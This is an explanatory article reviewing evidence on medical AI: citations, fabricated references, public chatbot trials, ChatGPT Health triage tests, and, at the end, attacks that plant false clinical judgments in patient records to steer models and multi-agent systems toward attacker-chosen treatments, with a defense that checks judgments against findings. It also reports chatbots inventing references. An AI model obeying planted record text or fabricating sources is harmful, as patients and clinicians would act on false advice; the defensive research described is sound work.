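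The 92% also describes only physicians who had read the cited passages and found them unconvincing, so it does not measure how often physicians resist advice without citations. Finding the passages unconvincing may have strengthened these physicians' confidence in their own answer, so citations might have protected some physicians while misleading others. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study does not show whether citations made physicians more or less resistant to wrong advice overall.

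Chanda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that displaying citations made wrong answers look well supported. This is plausible, and they cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even random citations increased people's trust in a model's answers. However, the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured their reported trust, not their decisions. To settle the question, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match their topic, and with no passages.

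The experiment made checking easier than usual. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and software highlighted the relevant sentences. In a clinic, a busy physician might open none of the sources. But the researchers also hid the sources' names and told the physicians not to look anything up elsewhere, which removed two ways of catching a mistake.

A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 with CORA scored 93.0% on the benchmark that supplied the physicians' questions, while the counts in the experiment imply that Llama-4 Scout was right in 87.5% of the decisions. But the study can't show whether physicians would be any better at resisting the wrong answers they still saw.

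### References that do not exist

CORA takes its passages from a fixed library, so the text it cites at least exists. The public chatbots in the BMJ Open study often cited text that did not exist, and experts judged about half of their answers problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

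Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reports that half of the questions were closed, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?", and that the researchers checked references for these. They asked for ten references each time. The chatbots supplied about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was 40%, and none of the 125 lists was fully accurate. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* describes errors ranging from wrong authors and broken links to invented papers.

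The published counts imply that 75 of the 125 answers to closed questions were not problematic, yet none came with an accurate reference list. A reader who found an invented paper would have good reason to distrust the list, but could not conclude that the answer was wrong.

The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the share of bad answers. It probably affected the references less, since a leading question does not require a model to invent an author. The age of the models matters more, as *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the ChatGPT version as 3.5, which dates from November 2022.

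Newer chatbots still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Giving no reference is less helpful than giving a good one but safer than giving a false one, because the reader can see that the answer has no listed source.

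Specialized services do much better on this point. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the papers supported the answers. OpenEvidence averaged about 33 citations per prompt, far more than a physician could read between patients. Chanda and colleagues left out questions with more than five cited passages because reading them would have taken too long.

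### What a citation would have to show

In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) distinguish three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and the decision they face. Retrieval from a reliable library mostly ensures that the source exists. In interviews, the physicians who described checking references looked at the source's reliability and methods, but a reliable source may still not support the claim.

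Retrieving sources does not guarantee that they support the claim either. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that only 54% of the responses from GPT-4 with web search were fully supported by their sources, partly because more than 20% of the responses had no sources. The model is old, but the method is still useful. The researchers used a language model to compare each statement with its sources, and doctors agreed with it on 105 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported. That suggests software can do some of the checking, although this sample can't show how many unsupported statements the software missed.

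The invented case of the dizzy woman shows why the third question matters. Her assistant could cite a genuine guideline that says lisinopril can cause low blood pressure on standing. But the guideline can't show that lisinopril is making her dizzy, since she stopped taking it months ago. Her physician would also need a citation for the claim that she takes the drug, and that citation would lead to the old medication list.

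Citations are also poor protection against omissions. They support what an answer contains, so her physician would not learn from them that nobody had asked about bleeding.

Peng and Feng suggest that citations may discourage checking when verification takes a lot of work, because readers may treat them as a "stopping cue", a sign that they need not look further. They have not tested this idea. If they are right, supplying sources is not enough to ensure that readers check the information, which is relevant to US rules about whether a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

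Chanda and colleagues propose three design changes to such systems. The first is to warn physicians when the search found only weak evidence. This is sensible, but a warning based on CORA's own judgment would not have helped in their experiment, because CORA had judged the evidence sufficient for every question they used, including those for which physicians saw wrong answers.

Their second proposal, to show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, addresses the problem more directly. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a related approach, in which software breaks a long answer into individual claims and checks each one. A physician could then see which sentence lacks support, rather than just getting a list of papers for the whole answer.

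The third proposal is to require an explicit check before physicians change their answers. The physicians in the experiment already made such a check when they rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, but it failed in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support. Focusing on whether the text supports CORA's answer can draw attention away from the alternatives. Asking physicians to find a sentence that rules out their own first answer might work better. If they can't find one, they have a reason to keep that answer.

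## A randomized test of chatbots with the public

Most people who ask a chatbot about their own health lack a physician's training to judge its advice, and many then decide alone whether to see a doctor. In a randomized trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people make that decision. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

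Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about conditions ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until all three agreed on what the patient should do. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each vignette. The vignettes included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

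The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups, each demographically similar to the national population. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant completed one or two vignettes, which gave 600 responses per group.

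For each vignette, participants said which service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The first answer counted as correct if it matched the doctors' choice, and the second if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

### People with chatbots did no better than people without

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
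| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions that participants named, average per response (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

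When the researchers gave the models the full text of the vignettes, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right service in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

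The choice of service matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to the emergency department for the wrong reason still gets seen. No chatbot group did significantly better or worse than the control group on this choice. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Even if participants had given the models every detail and followed their advice exactly, they would have chosen the wrong service in more than 40% of cases.

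### Where the information was lost

The table shows that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% when given the vignettes directly. Participants then often left that condition out of their final answers.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person with a vignette about gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

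Doctors get such details by asking for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis.

In the published transcripts of the two headache conversations that Bean described to NPR, both participants reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that participant to the emergency room. It suggested that the other might have a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room, according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The vignette described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain.

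Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why such small changes in wording altered the advice so much. There was one medical reason to treat these messages differently, since a sudden onset is typical of this kind of bleed. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous even though the message didn't mention a sudden onset.

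The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing symptoms. In two conversations, the model's first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, the model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number.

The advice behind the second loss was mixed, so the loss doesn't show that people ignored good advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. A person without medical training has little basis for choosing between a migraine and a bleed when a chatbot presents both as possible. Two participants apparently judged the chatbot as they would a person,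 and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered a conversation back from a mistake to the right answer.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A list counted as correct if any condition on it matched, so longer lists were more likely to be counted as correct. A model asked directly for relevant conditions may list more than a participant does.

### Why tests without people missed the problem

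Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use exam questions or have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both. The models usually passed exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where the people using it scored below 20%.

Simulated patients came closer to the human results but still outperformed real people. GPT-4o, playing a patient with no medical knowledge, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of simulated cases and chose the right service in 57.3%. Across the vignettes, the simulated scores for naming conditions showed no relationship to the human scores. A developer who relied on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well people do and would not learn which cases people find difficult.

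### Newer models and better questions

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three they tested. A GP who worked on the study says in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer models for triage suggest the same problems remain. The best-known of these tests, of ChatGPT Health, used written cases without human users, so it can't show whether people now communicate better with chatbots.

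Google has since studied a newer model with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked more about the symptoms before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. A list counted as accurate if any of its top five diagnoses matched the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

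The four chatbots that led the interview were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. This supports Bean and colleagues' explanation of the first loss, and suggests that developers can reduce it without a more knowledgeable model. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

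The results have two limits. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and clinicians evaluated the lists for 517 of them. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's diagnoses, whereas the Oxford trial scored people's decisions. A user given five possible diagnoses, including the right one, could still be unsure which to believe or where to seek care.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice described their symptoms by text to Google's AMIE, another interviewing chatbot. The researchers judged its diagnoses and management plans similar in overall quality to those of the patients' physicians, but they call for larger comparative studies. Neither Google study had a group using its usual sources of information, so neither repeated the comparison in which the chatbots in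 the Oxford study did badly.

A chatbot can also get missing details from a patient's medical records. In *ChatGPT Health*, an essay about OpenAI's product, Wachter writes that this has largely removed his reluctance to strongly recommend chatbots to patients. He asked it about a difficult decision over his own treatment, and its conclusion was close to that of two expert physicians. But Wachter is a physician, and Advisory Board (2026) quotes him as saying that deciding which details to give a chatbot takes "a lot of cognitive magic and experience". Records are also unlikely to include symptoms that have only just begun.

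### Trust in inaccurate answers

After the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. They had no way to know that they had done no better than the control group at choosing a service and worse at naming conditions.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied people's trust in medical answers from AI in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that people had sent to doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classified 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

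In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a random selection of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They imagined themselves as the patient and rated everything from 1 to 5 except validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
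| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated their trust in the less accurate AI answers only 0.2 points lower than in the more accurate ones. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate answers as the doctors' answers, and the small differences across the three types of answer could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, participants correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time.

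Some of the "low accuracy" answers, however, may have been only vague or incomplete, not dangerous, because an answer fell into this category if most of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The doctors' answers also made a weak comparison, since they were short forum posts and some were awkwardly written. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's answers and the doctors' about equally. Participants were also only imagining the illness, so they risked nothing by saying they would follow the advice.

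A small check with newer chatbots supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favorably and similarly. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were often the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

These findings are compatible with the Oxford trial, where people often left the chatbot's correct suggestion out of their answer. Shekar and colleagues showed people one answer at a time, and someone who trusts a chatbot in general can still pick the wrong item from its list.

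### A case of bromide poisoning

Survey respondents' willingness to follow advice is weak evidence of harm, but physicians have documented at least one patient who seems to have acted on a chatbot's answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

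The cause was bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was more common when over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to eliminate chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

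The chatbot's role is uncertain because the physicians never saw the conversation. They infer from the dates that the patient used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but they think the chatbot's answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. If he asked only about chemistry, the answer may have been accurate, and he may have applied it to food himself. The idea of removing chloride was his own.

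The physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible but does not show what he read. The missing question resembles the problem in the Oxford transcripts, because asking about the purpose could have revealed the danger. OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Those terms would not have helped the man, because he did not think he was treating a condition.

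### Better than what?

Wachter accepts that chatbots will make mistakes but objects to judging them against a perfect doctor. Americans sometimes wait months for a specialist, and Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* quotes him as saying that in many cases the alternative to a chatbot is "either bad or nothing". Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, makes the same argument in Scientific American.

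The Oxford control group directly tests part of this argument. Its members had no physician either, yet they chose services as well as the chatbot users did and named relevant conditions more often. People who can't see a doctor can usually still search the web, and for them these three chatbots offered no measurable advantage. Wachter cites the trial in his essay but says that GPT-4o gave wrong diagnoses and triage advice in about two-thirds of cases. Those errors were in the participants' final answers, and he doesn't mention that people without a chatbot did at least as well. Wachter discloses that OpenAI has expressed interest in supporting a documentary he is planning.

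The trial did not test whether a chatbot is better than nothing, because no group had to decide without help. The control group's sources were also unusually good. The NHS website is written for patients and matches the services that British participants had to choose from, while someone searching in another country may find worse information. Few search engines showed AI-written summaries when the trial took place, but a person who searches today may get a language model's answer.

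The case of the man with bromism shows that using a chatbot can also be worse than not using one. In his own reading, he had found only advice to eat less sodium, which would not have poisoned him. One case can't show how often this happens, and nobody has a comparable count of the people whom a chatbot persuaded to get help in time.

Whether chatbots help or harm probably depends on the task. Adam Rodman, a hospital physician and AI researcher at Harvard, discourages people from using them to triage emergencies but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards, according to KIOS. In those two situations, a physician can still correct a mistake.

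A registered trial described by Syfrah would test the "better than nothing" claim more directly. Participants first guess the condition and the care they need without help, then use either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. The first guess provides the comparison that the Oxford trial lacked.

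## ChatGPT Health and the recognition of emergencies

OpenAI built ChatGPT Health specifically for health questions, unlike the general-purpose chatbots in the Oxford trial. When it launched in January 2026, it was a separate area of ChatGPT where OpenAI encrypted conversations and kept them apart from a user's other chats. The company b.well (2026) connects it to US health care providers' medical records. Only a small group of early users had access at first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*.

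Some accounts greatly exaggerate how many people were using ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says it had about 40 million users a day, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) makes clear that this figure is for ChatGPT as a whole.

Two days after the launch, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing the product's **triage**, its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the product under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were.

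### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in 21 medical fields. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. They ran each vignette under 16 conditions, using a new conversation each time, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, and whether the message included a remark from a friend or relative or an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance.

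Three physicians on the team independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct urgency for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level of urgency for half of the vignettes and either of two adjacent levels for the other half.

The prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence score. It also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The patients were fictitious and had no medical records to connect, so the test did not cover that feature.

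### Results by level of urgency

The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

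Press reports give both 35% and 65% for the non-urgent cases. ChatGPT Health assessed 35% of them correctly and over-triaged 65%, meaning it judged them too urgent. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) wrongly describes the 64.8% as people told to seek immediate care. ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to the emergency department, and most of its errors were advice to book an ordinary appointment.

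Some of these errors are debatable. When a patient with a sore throat reported a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health correctly recommended staying at home all 16 times. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for strep. The physicians' answer was to stay at home in both versions, although the second left out the result that made this an easy choice.

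### Two emergencies behind the percentage

The 52% represents 33 of 64 responses, but those responses concern only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the number of under-triaged responses for each version:

| Emergency | Symptoms and history only | With test results |
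|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The rate was therefore 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, so the average doesn't represent either condition. The 16 responses to each vignette are also more like repeated answers to one question than 16 separate cases. A reviewer made this point in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), arguing that the researchers had not really stress-tested the model 960 times if most variations barely affected its answers.

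The under-triage rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers test. In response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Counting all six emergencies would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192), but that isn't the true rate for real emergencies either, because the researchers chose the mix. They also ran the added cases on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

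The results support the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with obvious signs but often failed to recognize them when the danger lay in how the patient's condition might develop. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, described the second kind to KIOS as cases with an "element of time".

### An explanation that names the danger

In diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat for fuel, which releases acids into the blood. DKA can be fatal if untreated. The patient in the test was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was very thirsty, urinated often and felt slightly sick. The patient's blood sugar was 320 mg/dL, far above normal, and the blood was already slightly acidic.

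ChatGPT Health identified the condition. One response described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis", and others warned that it could progress. But five of the 16 responses told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. They pointed out that the patient was alert, could sip fluids and had normal kidney results, and some called this reassuring.

These observations were accurate, but they described how ill the patient was at that moment, while the decision depended on how ill the patient could be by the next day. A reader without medical training would have little reason to notice the difference, because the explanation includes the correct diagnosis, a warning and the patient's own results. The correct diagnosis could even make the wrong advice more convincing.

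When the message contained no test results, ChatGPT Health sent the same patient to the emergency department all 16 times. When results were included, the normal values may have made the abnormal ones seem less serious. This is a concern because the product connects to medical records, and more data could sometimes make its advice worse. But the effect appeared in only one scenario. Test results slightly reduced under-triage of the asthma attack, and they cut over-triage in the non-urgent cases from 95% to 34%.

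The confidence scores gave users no useful warning of wrong answers. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. Other products have the same weakness. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 emergencies that chatbots under-triaged, each time reporting high confidence.

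### Relatives who play down symptoms

Some of the messages included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health changed its usual recommendation in 13.3% of responses with a remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% of responses without one (8 of 240), a fourfold difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 from a statistical model that compares responses to the same vignette, which does not mean that changes were 12 times as common.

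The effect was also less one-sided than the paper's abstract suggests. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was no more common with a remark than without. This fits the finding on MedMisBench that models resist false claims from a patient better than false claims from an authority.

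Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

### Inconsistent suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

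The researchers then tested five more scenarios, for a total of seven scenarios and 14 vignettes. The banner appeared at least once for four of the 14 vignettes. Responses could still give acceptable advice without it. In the 27-year-old's case, every response recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, though a person in crisis may need a phone number immediately.

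Nadkarni said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably in lower-risk cases. The evidence for this is weak. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had thought of a method, 23 of 96 to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to a patient who only wished not to wake up. All 16 came from one vignette, and all 23 from one scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. The alerts were still unpredictable, which is a serious problem in itself.

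### Did the format cause the errors?

OpenAI's main objection is that people do not use the product this way. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also argues that such questions can change the assessment of risk.

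A peer reviewer had also called the prompts unrepresentative and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged the limitation but did not run that test. They argue that real users leave out symptoms and so would probably get no better results.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the original 60 vignettes without the added remarks or obstacles to care. They also had each vignette rewritten as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency had not changed. Two language models then converted the free-text answers to the original four levels.

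| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

OpenAI is therefore right that the format matters, but a more natural format did not make the models look safer. When the prompts used the patient's wording, the models under-triaged more than twice as often when they answered in free text as when they answered with a single letter.

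Much of this increase may come from the scale, which has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". For DKA described only by symptoms, the models typically told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones (the acids) immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The grading models had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore "if" advice like this, so they often recorded the answer as 24 to 48 hours. A patient who followed the whole answer could be in hospital that evening, but one who remembered only "get seen today" might wait for a clinic appointment.

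An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues had suggested the opposite. On their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 multiple-choice attempts but recommended it in all 25 free-text answers. The researchers first concluded that natural interaction corrects triage errors, but withdrew the general claim after testing the original vignettes.

Changing the format did not solve the asthma case. With symptoms only, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text answers to the patient's wording. The physician who checked the rewrites doubted that this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed emergency care immediately. Asthma accounts for 28 of the original 33 errors, so if a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours were also acceptable for asthma, only the five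 DKA errors would remain. But this is one physician's opinion against that of three who independently chose the emergency department.

### Follow-up questions and later versions

None of these tests let the patient reply, so OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions remains untested. The argument is plausible, since Google's symptom chatbots were more accurate when they led the interview. Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected free-text answers to prompts in the patient's wording. Of these answers, 60% recommended more urgent care only if something the model did not know was true, and 37% asked the patient a question. The researchers call a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. However, conversation alone does not guarantee good decisions, because participants in the Oxford trial could exchange messages with the chatbot and still chose badly.

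OpenAI also told KIOS that some of the problems came from an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since corrected them. In context, OpenAI seems to have meant the Oxford trial. This would have been a weak objection to the Mount Sinai test at the time, because the researchers tested the live product within days of its launch.

The product has changed since January, but evidence of improvement is limited. The 16.7% for newer models is not directly comparable with the earlier 52%, because the two figures cover different sets of responses. On the same four messages, without added remarks or obstacles, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of four. A single response is too little evidence to show whether the newer models are better.

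*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses on questions about breathing and lung problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. This is encouraging given the earlier failures on asthma, but the questions were different and the researchers tested the general chatbot. The retests also used general models, not ChatGPT Health, so they cannot confirm the accuracy that OpenAI claimed for the product in July.

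## Two technical defenses against planted text

Language models often follow a false claim in a record even though they reject the same claim when asked to check it separately. Sakib and colleagues used this observation to design a defense based on the logic of the SOAP note. They tested it on single models and on multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents discuss a case before deciding.

### Why AI agents do not protect one another

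An agent in these systems is a language model with an assigned role, such as cardiologist. MDAgents rates the difficulty of a case and assigns the case to a single agent, a team or several teams. In MedAgents, specialist agents analyze the case, vote on a joint report and revise it until they agree.

This helps when the agents' errors are independent, because the others can outvote one that makes a mistake. If three reviewers each err independently in 20% of cases, at least two of them err in only about 10% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). But their errors are not independent when they all read the same planted text, which can push them all toward the same wrong answer.

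This happened in MDAgents when it ran on Llama-3.3-70B. Sakib and colleagues found that most agents on a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and almost two-thirds with one. The wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against Llama alone (52.2%). With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 28.7% for the single model, 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents, so discussion helped only a little.

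Limiting each agent to the information it needs helps against some attacks. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, rebuilt a program that writes hospital reports so that several agents each received only the data and tools for their part of the job. Along with other controls, this cut the success rate of attacks with goals outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools, from 21.7% to 2.5%. But false text in a record's free-text fields still changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 23 of 30 before, because the agent that wrote the report had to read those fields. Kearns used small, inexpensive models and ran each attack once per model, so these rates are approximate.

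### Checking judgments against findings

The defense does not search for planted text. It checks whether the patient's findings support the clinical judgments behind a decision, in four steps:

1. A small language model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings are what the patient reported and what clinicians observed, measured or did, as in the first two parts of a SOAP note. Judgments are diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims. An unclear sentence counts as a judgment.
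2. Once the system has made its decision, a larger model reads the judgments and determines whether any of them supports that decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's decision, and its instructions tell it to ignore who made the claim.
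4. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again from what is left.

Sakib and colleagues illustrate this with a newborn exposed to HIV. MDAgents correctly recommended zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After the researchers added a note that expert consensus favored reassurance, MDAgents recommended reassurance and follow-up instead.

The labeling model classified the planted note as a judgment, along with a true statement that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. The planted note supported the new decision, so the defense checked both statements. The true one passed because it fit the findings, but the planted note failed. Without the note, MDAgents recommended zidovudine again.

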